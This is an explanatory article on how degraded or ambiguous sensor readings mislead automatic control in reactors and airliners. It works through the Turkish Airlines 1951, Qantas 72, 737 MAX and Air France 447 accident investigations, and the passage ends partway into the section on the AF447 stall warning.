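# Keeping automated systems safe when their sensors are degraded or ambiguous: evidence from nuclear and aviation incidents

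## Sensors, automatic control and the ways a reading can mislead

Automatic control systems fly airliners for most of each journey, hold the pressure in nuclear reactors steady and, increasingly, drive cars. They depend on sensors, which turn physical quantities such as pressure, angle or distance into signals that a computer or a person can use. Sensors break, and even a working sensor can give a misleading reading in conditions its designers did not plan for. A control system that does not account for this keeps acting on the wrong reading, as quickly and forcefully as before. Aviation and nuclear power have long experience of the problem, and their engineers and accident investigators have documented it in detail.

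### The control loop

An automatic system takes a measurement, infers the equipment's condition from it, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the equipment, the next measurement reflects the change, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop.

One automatic control loop holds the pressure of the cooling water in a nuclear reactor. Training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a master controller that compares the measured pressure with a setpoint, normally 2,235 pounds per square inch. The controller uses the difference to operate electric heaters, which raise the pressure, and water sprays and a relief valve, which lower it. If the pressure sensor reads 100 pounds too high, the controller lowers the pressure until the reading returns to 2,235, and the true pressure settles near 2,135. Every display that uses that sensor then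 looks normal, because the controller has lowered the true pressure by the amount of the error.

It helps to distinguish the state of the world (the actual pressure, speed or height), the reading (the value the sensor delivers) and the indication (what a dial or screen shows once the electronics have processed the reading). These can differ even when nothing is broken. An ordinary altimeter measures air pressure, which falls with height, and converts it into feet, assuming the pilot has set the correct local pressure. *Flight Instruments*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a flight in Texas on which the pilot leaves the altimeter set to 29.94 inches of mercury when the correct setting at the destination is 29.69. An inch of mercury corresponds to about 1,000 feet, so the aircraft flies about 250 feet lower than its altimeter shows.

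### What the aircraft instruments measure

A pitot tube has a forward-facing opening that captures the total pressure of the oncoming air. Small holes in the side of the aircraft, called static ports, pick up the pressure of the surrounding air. The difference between the two is the dynamic pressure, which the airspeed indicator converts to a speed. At low speeds, q = ½ρv², where q is the dynamic pressure, ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed.

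Lift depends on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the oncoming air and a straight line from the front edge of the wing to the back. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which it decreases and the wing stalls. This kind of stall does not involve the engines. The FAA points out that an aircraft can stall at any speed, whereas the critical angle for a given configuration does not change with weight or bank angle.

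An angle-of-attack vane is a small winglet on the outside of the fuselage that swings into line with the airflow, while an electrical component measures how far it has turned. According to Aviation Week's *AOA Measures Have Their Limits*, a device mounted on the aircraft can only estimate the true angle at the wing. *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014* (Campbell, 2019) lists several sources of error: the vane disturbs the flow it measures, is slightly lopsided from manufacturing, and bends under air loads. A computer corrects for these effects, and stall-warning equipment then compares the corrected angle with a critical angle that itself shifts with the flaps, the landing gear and ice. The 737 has one vane on each side of the nose, and its computers also use the angle to help work out other flight data, so a bad vane can corrupt the displayed airspeed and altitude,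 according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026).

A radio altimeter sends a low-powered radio signal downward and picks up the reflection, which gives the height above whatever lies below the aircraft. A pressure altimeter normally gives height above sea level. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a rule signed in July, explains that the radio altimeter's reading determines when the pilot or the autopilot raises the nose for touchdown (the flare) and when engine power is reduced for landing. A wrong height at that stage can cause a hazardous manoeuvre, and the pilot might not detect the error in time.

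### How a reactor keeps its core covered

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps drive water through the core, where the nuclear fuel heats it, and on to the steam generators. There the hot water flows inside tubes and boils a separate supply of water outside them, making the steam that turns the turbine. Each pump moves roughly 100,000 gallons a minute, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*. High pressure keeps the water in the loop liquid. The fuel has to stay under liquid water, because steam carries heat away far less well and uncovered fuel overheats.

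A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, sets the pressure in the cooling loop. When the loop warms, its water expands into the tank and squeezes the steam, which raises the pressure. When the loop cools, the water level in the tank and the pressure drop. If the sprays in the tank cannot hold a rise in pressure, relief valves open and let steam out. A relief valve that sticks open is therefore a leak in the cooling loop. Trainees on an NRC course learn how to tell whether these valves are open or leaking, and how a relief-valve failure could lead to core damage.

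Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fission products keep decaying, and this decay heat can damage the fuel if nothing removes it. If the loop loses water, emergency systems inject more, mixed with boron to absorb neutrons. High-pressure pumps handle small breaks, where the loop stays pressurised, and low-pressure pumps handle large ones. Tanks under nitrogen pressure discharge without electricity once the loop pressure falls far enough. Each pumped system has two pumps, either of which can supply the flow.

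### How readings go wrong

The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure occurs when the component no longer does its job. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In a lidar, a weakening laser is a fault, and the absence of distant objects from its data is an error. If the car loses track of the vehicle ahead, that is a failure. Faults can be permanent, intermittent or transient. Intermittent faults cause particular trouble in maintenance because the sensor may work normally on the test bench.

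*Tureis*, a paper on smart-home sensors, draws a further line. *Tureis* (2026) distinguishes faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running and producing incorrect data. A computer can easily detect silence, so the running sensor is usually the greater danger. The main forms in aircraft and power plants are these:

| Fault | What reaches the computer or display | Example |
|---|---|---|
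| Lost signal | Nothing, or an impossible value | Radio interference drowns the echo that a radio altimeter needs |
| Frozen value | The last value, unchanging | Blocked static ports leave an altimeter at the height where the blockage happened |
| Drift | An error that grows slowly | A gyroscopic heading indicator creeps by up to 15 degrees an hour as the Earth turns |
| Spike | A brief, sharp jump | An electrical disturbance corrupts a few samples |
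| Plausible but wrong value | A believable number | A blocked pitot tube yields a rising airspeed during a climb |
| Command in place of result | The order that someone sent, whatever happened next | A lamp goes out when a valve receives the signal to close, even if the valve sticks open |

A single cause can produce several kinds of misleading reading. If ice blocks a pitot tube but leaves its drain hole open, the airspeed reading falls to zero. If both openings block, the reading freezes while the aircraft stays level, and in steady cruise it looks correct. In a climb, the reading becomes plausible but wrong, because the pressure in the tube stays trapped while the outside pressure drops. For example, an aircraft flying at 100 knots near sea level has a dynamic pressure of about 1,620 pascals. Climbing 1,000 feet lowers the outside pressure by about 3,390 pascals, which roughly triples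 the pressure difference across the instrument. Because indicated speed varies with the square root of that difference, the reading rises to about 175 knots with no change in the actual speed. A pilot who slows down in response moves towards a stall.

Definitions of drift vary. *Tureis* uses the term for a deviation that develops gradually, while *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which tests prediction software on artificially corrupted data, models it as a constant offset. Gradual drift is harder to catch because no single step looks abnormal. Sudden jumps can also mislead software if they last. For example, a vane that hits a bird can swing to a very high angle and stay there, and software that only waits for a spike to pass may eventually accept the new value.

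The lamp in the table can mislead even though no sensor is broken. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006), a set of MIT lectures on system safety, includes among the checks a monitor can make whether a device is receiving its required input and whether it is producing the desired output. A lamp wired to the closing signal checks only the input, so operators who read it as the valve's position are making an inference that the wiring does not support.

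### Degraded and ambiguous input

Input is degraded when a reading is missing, noisy, late or less accurate than the system assumes. Fog degrades lidar input by scattering the laser pulses, so the sensor registers fewer points over a shorter range. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits because the sensor is not broken. Possenti and colleagues nonetheless classify fog as a fault because it corrupts the output just as a worn part does.

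Input is ambiguous when the readings fit more than one state of the world or contradict each other. For example, a rising water level in the pressuriser may mean that the reactor loop has gained water, or that the water already in it has heated up and expanded. Even an accurate level gauge may not show which has happened. Better gauges fix degraded input, but ambiguous input requires either a different kind of measurement, such as temperature, or acknowledging that the state is still unknown.

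### Channels, voting and limits on automation

A channel is one complete path from a sensor through its electronics to the computer or display that uses it. Redundancy means having more than one channel for the same quantity. Comparing two channels can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so many systems have three or more and use voting, a rule that combines the channels into one value or decision. A common rule is to act only when two of three agree.

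Voting fails when the wrong channels agree, which can happen in a common-cause failure, where one cause makes several channels fail together. Most airliners have two or three radio altimeters, but all of them operate in the same radio band, so a strong transmitter on neighbouring frequencies could plausibly disturb the whole set. The FAA rule requires altimeters that withstand this interference, with a deadline of the end of 2030 for airlines. A more general defence is diversity, which means measuring or inferring the same quantity by different physical principles or equipment, so that one cause is less likely to affect every channel.

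Sensors of different types can still share a source of error. Campbell found some evidence that displaying angle of attack helps pilots recognise a pitot failure, since the vane that measures the angle does not use the pitot tube. This holds if the display shows the angle in degrees. Some displays instead use a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the stall. That scale depends on the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound), which comes from the pitot system, so a pitot failure makes the reading wrong too.

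Leveson describes other drawbacks of redundancy. Extra equipment adds complexity, which causes its own failures, and it can create false confidence. It also makes spurious trips (automatic shutdowns or interventions when nothing is wrong) more likely.

A runtime monitor separately checks a system while it runs and can reject its output or switch to a fallback. Some monitors compare a sensor's reading with the value predicted by a model or another sensor, and the difference is called the residual. Boeing has developed five monitors for the 737 MAX that test whether an angle-of-attack vane behaves as physics requires. At takeoff, for instance, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If it does not, the software withholds the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" with the side of the faulty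 vane. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they contained. This is the manufacturer's own account, and past failures cannot show how the monitors would handle a new kind of failure.

An authority limit restricts how far automation may move the controls, which limits the harm a wrong reading can do if it gets past every check. The other common last resort is hand-back, in which the automation disengages and returns control to a person.

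### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system goes to a predefined safe state when its inputs are lost or in doubt. In the old railway semaphore, a broken cable lets the signal drop to "stop". Leveson writes that this approach requires a safe state to exist and the warning to come early enough for the system to reach it. She notes that shutdown software in nuclear plants keeps its variables in the "trip" state and needs a positive change to leave it, so the default is shutdown.

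A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault because stopping is not safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and switching off everything that depends on a doubtful sensor may remove something the crew needs. Some aircraft are too unstable for any pilot to fly by hand, so they carry simpler analogue backup controls. Without these, the automation could not safely hand control back to the pilot.

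A reactor is fail-safe in its chain reaction and has to be fail-operational in its cooling. An operator can usually shut the chain reaction down, and a false shutdown is more a financial loss than a safety problem. But the fuel continues to produce decay heat, so the pumps, the valves and the instruments that show whether water covers the core must keep working long afterwards.

Designers can address these difficulties in several ways, each with a drawback. They can have the system compare sensors before acting on any one of them, which adds equipment and spurious trips. They can show the crew that two channels disagree instead of displaying a single figure, though this gives the crew an extra problem at a bad moment. They can limit the automation's authority when its data are doubtful, which also limits how much it can help if an alarming reading turns out to be true.

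Keeping people able to diagnose sensor faults can also help keep automated systems safe. People need easy access to raw readings, practice in using them, and alarms that don't make it hard to think. Canada's aviation regulator, for example, required Boeing to fit a switch that silences a false stall warning, because the constant shaking of the control column made it harder to keep flying safely. Diagnosis matters most when the last resort is to hand control back to a person, because that person has to work with the same sensors that caused the automation to fail.

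## Accident reports: automation that acted on one faulty sensor

Accident investigators read the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, test the surviving equipment and replay the flight in a simulator to work out what led to what, often to the second. Their reports are therefore good evidence of how a wrong reading gets from a sensor to the controls, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because an investigation usually starts with a crash and few people look into flights on which the crew dealt with the same fault and landed.

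Sensor faults can be far more common than reports of them. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed at Amsterdam after one of its two radio altimeters reported a height of minus eight feet. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives figures that accident reports rarely include. In 2008 Boeing received two reports of a false height putting the engine controls of this 737 generation into landing mode too early. Yet it estimated that one of an aircraft's two altimeters had given a wrong height without warning 456 times that year, or about once in 17,500 flight hours. The crashed aircraft's recordings showed 148 wrong heights over 1,143 flights, and its pilots had logged only a few of them.

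Recordings also show what pilots did but not why. Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher who studied the crew's actions for the Board, warned in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) that such data always allow more than one explanation. Hindsight makes the pilots' reasons even harder to judge, because a cue that looks obvious after the crash was one of many at the time.

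The three cases below have something in common: the aircraft carried at least one other channel that was reading correctly.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

The 737's autothrottle, which sets engine power to hold a chosen speed, takes its height from the left radio altimeter. It switches to the right one only if the left one marks its data as unusable. The Dutch Safety Board traces this arrangement to the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side. On the day of the accident, the first officer, who was still under supervision, was flying from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot engaged. That autopilot used the right altimeter, which was giving correct readings.

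The altimeter's computer labels every height it sends. "Normal" means other systems may use the value. "Fail warn" means the computer has found a fault, and a warning flag appears on the pilot's display. "Non computed data" means the returning signal is too weak, as it always is above the altimeter's range. The left computer labelled its reading of minus eight feet "normal", so no flag appeared and the autothrottle kept using it. The altimeter reads between minus two and minus six feet when the aircraft's wheels are on the runway, so minus eight was impossible, but it was within the range the system accepted.

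The Board never found the cause, and the computer passed its self-test after the crash. Its manufacturer suggested that the radio signal might have passed straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one without reaching the ground.

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, which left it about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that leads down to the runway. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, which called for idle thrust. As they began the descent, the autothrottle entered "retard flare", the mode that closes the thrust levers just before touchdown. This mode requires a height below 27 feet and flaps extended to at least position 15, and both conditions now appeared to hold. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes how the autothrottle and the autopilot then diverged. With the engines at idle, the autopilot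 could stay on the glide path only by raising the nose further and further, which slowed the aircraft.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09–10:24:23 | 2,000 | about 170 | Autothrottle enters landing mode; engines go to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | Autopilot joins the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | Crew selects full flaps, then a speed of 144 knots |
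| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | Speed falls through the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 | – | Thrust levers reach full power; the wing has already stalled |

The pilots had several cues that something was wrong. The captain's display showed minus eight feet, and earlier in the descent he had said "radio altimeter" after an unexplained landing-gear warning. Two guidance bars vanished from the same display. The speed was falling, the frame around the speed reading began to flash at 126 knots, and the nose was unusually high. But only the word "RETARD" on both pilots' displays pointed directly to the autothrottle. Dekker points out that this word also appears in an ordinary descent mode, in which the autothrottle still protects against low speed.

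The pilots' manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle always uses the left altimeter. In 2004, Boeing added a warning not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing with a broken altimeter, but the warning was in a guide that crews consult before departure if a component is already broken. Crews had no such instruction for an altimeter that failed in flight.

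When the stall warning shook the control column, the first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full power nine seconds after the warning. Simulator tests indicated that normal recovery technique could save the aircraft if started within about five seconds of the warning. Once stalled, a 737-800 needs roughly 500 to 800 feet to recover, and this one had 400 to 450. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

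The same problem had occurred on this aircraft on each of the two previous days. At London Heathrow on 23 February, both autopilots disconnected at 500 feet, the thrust levers moved back, and the crew took over after four seconds. At Damascus on 24 February, the landing mode stayed active for 94 seconds, and the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value at 1,400 feet. The crew recovered and re-engaged the autothrottle, but the mode returned ten seconds later. Neither crew made a log entry, because the fault did not recur on the way home or could not be reproduced on the ground.

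Since 2006, new 737s had been built with software that compared the two altimeters and allowed the landing mode only if their heights were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not run it because they had another supplier's autothrottle, and no regulator had required such a check. The Board's tests showed that the comparison did not always prevent the false landing mode. The newer autothrottle also acted on heights labelled "non computed data", which it was designed to ignore.

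### Qantas 72

On Qantas flight 72, false data from one of the Airbus A330's three angle-of-attack channels pitched the aircraft nose down, even though its flight control computers compared the channels 25 times a second. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its report *In-flight upset* (2011) explains step by step how the computers' logic allowed this.

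Each of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units supplies speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack to other systems. On 7 October 2008, at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, for all of these. Many arose when the unit's processor attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. The unit marked the angle-of-attack spikes as valid.

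For most quantities the flight control computers used the median of the three values, which is a form of voting: one wild value can never be the middle one. The designers avoided the median for angle of attack because two of the three vanes sit close together on the right side of the nose. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both of those can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct vane on the left. The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and relied on two safeguards:

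- If any vane differed from the median by more than a set amount for over one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as vane 1 or 2 differed by that amount, the computers stopped using the live average and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

Together these handled nearly every fault. A single short spike was over before the 1.2-second hold ended, and a lasting error led to rejection after one second. But when the hold ended, the computers accepted the next average of vanes 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting how fast it could change. If one spike started the hold and a second was present when it expired, the false value went straight into the control calculation.

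Airbus simulations reproduced the aircraft's movements using a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a spike of 50.6 degrees, which average about 26 degrees. The computers responded as though the aircraft was about to stall. Their stall protection moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) by 4 degrees, and a separate correction for high-speed flight added 6, close to the largest nose-down movement the two functions could command. A larger error would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have switched off the stall protection.

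Unit 1 failed at 04:40:26 Universal Time. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the crew began to receive stall warnings, overspeed warnings and many caution messages, most of them false. At 04:42:27 the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and it lost 690 feet before returning to its previous altitude. A weaker pitch-down followed at 04:45:08. The movements injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

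An earlier version of the algorithm had no 1.2-second hold. During an Airbus A340 test flight in December 1991, the two vanes on one side briefly gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct vane. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to handle this common-cause failure, but the change made it vulnerable to a fault in a single unit. The company's safety assessment did identify an uncommanded pitch-down as a possible result of false angle-of-attack data, but the only cause it found was two units failing at the same time.

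According to the ATSB, this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate below 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The certification guidance allowed a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour for a failure classed as "hazardous", so the design met it. But a rate based on a single event is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6 events, and the upper end gives 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the permitted range.

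ATSB (2011) lists the stages of the repair. Within eight days, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected unit if a particular fault message appeared. Qantas's A330s received new software by November 2009. The software still averages vanes 1 and 2, but without the 1.2-second hold, and it checks each vane for oscillation over time. If it finds any, it rejects air data from that vane's unit for the rest of the flight and suppresses the false stall warnings the unit would cause.

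### Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software on the 737 MAX that lowers the nose at high angles of attack when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. It moves the horizontal stabiliser, the main tail surface, which has far more effect over time than the elevators attached to it. The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes at a time. Two MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

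Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement vane and that nobody had caught the error. Because a miscalibrated vane gives a steady wrong value, MCAS responded as if the aircraft were constantly close to a stall.

FAA (2020), the US regulator's account of its review, explains how one wrong sensor value led to repeated nose-down commands. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by a fixed amount. The pilot countered with the electric trim switch on the control column, and releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, with the vane still reading high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. MCAS did not adjust each command for how far the stabiliser had already moved, so the commands could add up until the elevators could no longer hold the nose up.

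The original safety analysis relied on pilots to break this cycle. Boeing assumed they would recognise and counter a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. The accident crews also faced false stall warnings and unreliable airspeed and altitude readings at the same time, so one bad vane looked like several separate faults. A message that the two vanes disagreed would have helped them connect these symptoms. Boeing had meant the message to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

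The redesign changed each link in this sequence.

The MCAS software now reads both angle-of-attack vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, MCAS does not activate. Leaving it off is the safe response to a disagreement because the aircraft remains flyable without it. The threshold has to allow for ordinary differences between two working vanes, so a smaller error can still go undetected.

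MCAS can now act only once for each high-angle event. It can act again only after the measured angle has returned to a low value, so a vane stuck at a high reading can no longer trigger repeated commands.

MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the elevator. This limits the damage if the comparison between the two vanes fails, for example because both are wrong in the same direction.

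The disagreement message now works on every MAX. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency and abnormal procedures, and the FAA required airlines to test both vanes on each aircraft before it flew again.

These changes did not settle whether two vanes were enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency pressed for a third source of the angle, either another sensor or a value calculated from other measurements, such as speed and acceleration. It allowed the MAX to return in January 2021 on the understanding that Boeing would develop one. The FAA argued that with the new software no single vane failure could endanger the aircraft. Critics objected that when the vanes disagreed, pilots would still not know which one to believe, and a false stall warning would still shake the control column.

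In December 2022, Congress addressed both complaints with a law requiring the MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing aircraft must have both within three years of the FAA certifying the largest version, the MAX 10. The enhanced system is the set of five monitors that Boeing described in 2026. The monitors check each vane separately, so they can identify the faulty side without a third vane.

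### Whether the crews should have coped

Of the three accidents, Turkish Airlines 1951 has the strongest evidence that the pilots could have prevented it. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew failed to monitor the speed and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. The speed was below the selected value for 24 seconds before the column shook. Turkish Airlines required crews to abandon a landing in poor visibility if they had not finished their preparations by 1,000 feet, and this crew was still reading the checklist at 500 feet. The pilot in the observer's seat, who was there to catch such lapses, was busy with a message to the cabin.

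In 2004 Boeing also reviewed two reports of the landing mode engaging early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, it decided that pilots had enough warning to intervene. Later events seemed to support this conclusion. Between April and September 2009, four more 737 crews encountered the fault. Each took manual control of the thrust within ten seconds, and the speed never fell more than 4 knots below the selected value.

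But those four crews had advantages. Boeing had sent a notice about the accident to every 737 operator on 4 March 2009, so they may well have known what to look for. In three of the cases the thrust levers moved back at about 150 feet, where a pilot expects engine power and is watching the speed closely. One pilot had a hand on the levers and felt them move. At Damascus and Amsterdam the aircraft needed to slow down, so idle engines looked right. Both crews took roughly a minute and a half to react, but the Damascus crew was at 1,400 feet when it reacted.

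Dekker argues that the automation's design explains the crew's behaviour better than carelessness does. The pilots knew that the left altimeter was faulty and were flying on the right autopilot. According to all their training, this isolated the problem. They could discover otherwise only by noticing that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and the autothrottle had not changed mode. The captain had close to 11,000 hours on the 737, and the airline's training at least matched the industry standard, so Dekker doubts that other crews would be much safer. He adds that if pilots are only told to watch the automation more closely, one failed sensor can still cause a crash.

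Dekker and the Board disagree about the landing approach. Dekker finds no persuasive evidence that the crew was rushed, since only the final flap setting and the checklist remained. The Board replies in effect that the 1,000-foot rule exists for this situation, because it frees pilots to watch the instruments. Both accept that the crew could not have known how the left altimeter and the autothrottle were connected. The Board therefore recommended better autothrottle software and an assessment of an audible low-speed warning, as well as regular practice in recovering from stalls.

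The Qantas case is closer to a controlled comparison, because the same kind of unit failed in the same way three times. In September 2006 a crew switched off the faulty unit after 30 minutes, having noticed an intermittent warning light. In October 2008 the crew of flight 72 had two minutes before the first pitch-down, with no light or message pointing to the right switch, and the ATSB judged that nobody could reasonably have expected them to find it. In December 2008 another Qantas crew, using the procedure that Airbus had issued after the accident, switched the unit off in 28 seconds. Three flights are a small sample, but the difference between 30 minutes and 28 seconds is hard to attribute to skill.

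A procedure was not enough to keep the 737 MAX safe. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised runaway-stabiliser procedure, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later. There is some case for blaming the crews. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the electric power to the stabiliser and completed their flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued in 2022 that the Ethiopian crew could also have recovered by following the existing procedures.

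The FAA's review then required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an abnormal procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Applying that rule to the whole system uncovered another failure, in the flight control computers, that was extremely unlikely but would have needed prompt action from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers' stabiliser commands and stops any that are wrong.

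## Accident reports: several sensors wrong at the same time

In the Turkish, Qantas and 737 MAX cases, at least one other channel was reading correctly, so better use of it could have exposed the fault. A common-cause failure can remove that option, whether the wrong readings agree or disagree with each other. Ice led to one crash of each kind between November 2008 and June 2009. The later crash, Air France flight 447, is much better documented.

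### Air France 447: ice in three pitot tubes

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled near 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The A330 has three pitot tubes, one each for the captain's instruments, the first officer's and the standby set. Each tube supplies its own independently wired speed channel, and a separate unit controls its heating. But all three tubes on this aircraft were the same model and were exposed to the same air at the same moment.

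Cloud near tropical storms can contain large numbers of ice crystals. The crystals bounce off the aircraft's skin and leave no visible ice, but some enter the pitot tubes. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain can clear the water, they pile up inside. The pressure in the tube then falls towards that of the surrounding air, and the speed reading drops sharply. The blockage usually clears by itself within a minute or two.

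Other systems use the speed, so the error spreads. The BEA worked through an example for an A330 in cruise:

| Quantity | True value | Value computed with a blocked tube |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Indicated airspeed (knots) | 272 | 97 |
| Altitude (feet) | 35,000 | about 34,700 |
| Outside temperature (°C) | −54 | −31 |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The displayed altitude changes because the computer uses the Mach number to correct the reading from the static ports. The ports were working, but the altimeter showed a sudden loss of about 300 feet and the vertical speed display showed a descent that was not happening.

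The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one differed too much from the others, they rejected it and averaged the remaining two, and if those two then disagreed, they rejected both. A further check was triggered if the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. That is a deceleration of about 1.6 g, far more than an airliner can manage in level flight, so a fall that fast suggests that several tubes are blocked.

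At about 2:10:04 Universal Time, the first officer's speed reading dropped sharply. The captain's dropped within a second, and the standby reading about three seconds later. Three unrelated faults would almost never occur so close together. A later section explains how shared causes make such estimates unreliable. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle, disconnected a few seconds later and left the engines at their last setting, which was slightly too low for level flight.

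Up to this point the computers had worked as designed. They detected that the speed readings were unreliable and stopped acting on them, which the autothrottle at Amsterdam did not do. The safety of the flight now depended on the handover of control to the pilots.

### What the pilots received

The captain had left the cockpit for his rest period eight minutes earlier, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots at the controls was flying.

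When the airspeed readings were lost, the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning. The aircraft also responded differently to sideways stick movements. It kept trimming itself in pitch, so the pilot did not have to pull harder as the speed fell. On a conventional aircraft, having to pull harder is a cue that a stall is near.

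The BEA's simulation indicates that if nobody had touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in height. The published procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on this kind of stability. Crews were to switch off the automatic systems, then set a known nose angle and engine power, which together keep the speed within safe limits without anyone measuring it. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up.

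| Time | Height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 | Autopilot disconnects; the nose rises to 11 degrees over the next few seconds |
| 2:10:16 | climbing | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | about 37,000 | The captain's display recovers and shows 223 knots, a loss of about 50 |
| 2:10:51 | about 37,500 | Stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot selects full power and keeps pulling |
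| about 2:11:06 | about 38,000 | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | about 35,000 | Captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | 0 | Aircraft hits the sea |

Ice made the captain's speed display wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument wrong for 54 and the first officer's display wrong for 61 at most. The captain's display was showing the right speed again when the continuous stall warning began.

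The pilots had little help working out what had happened. A check in the flight control computers, designed for iced pitot tubes, had triggered, but the cockpit's fault display showed no message that the speeds disagreed. The display listed consequences: the autopilot and autothrust were off, and the control law had changed. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning for this condition.

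The flight director, which draws two bars on each pilot's display to show where to steer, made matters worse. The bars vanished when the computers rejected the airspeed readings, then came back automatically once two readings had agreed for about a second. They returned in a mode that held a climb, with a target of 6,000 feet a minute at first and 1,400 later. A pilot who followed them would have kept the nose up, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying may have done so. The autopilot and autothrust stayed off until someone pressed a button, and the BEA wanted Europe's regulator to consider the same rule for the bars. Agreement between two readings is weak evidence that they are correct, because two tubes with similar blockages can give the same wrong speed.

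None of this fully explains why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The BEA lists possible reasons, including the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, the false drop in indicated height, his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud and a fear of overspeed. It ruled out a badly adjusted seat but does not say which of the other reasons applied, and the recordings probably cannot show this.

### Why the stall warning stopped

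The angle-of-attack vanes work on a different principle from pitot tubes, and ice had not blocked them, so they should have been a diverse source of information about the stall. But the warning software used the measured speed in two places, so the pitot fault also affected the stall warning.

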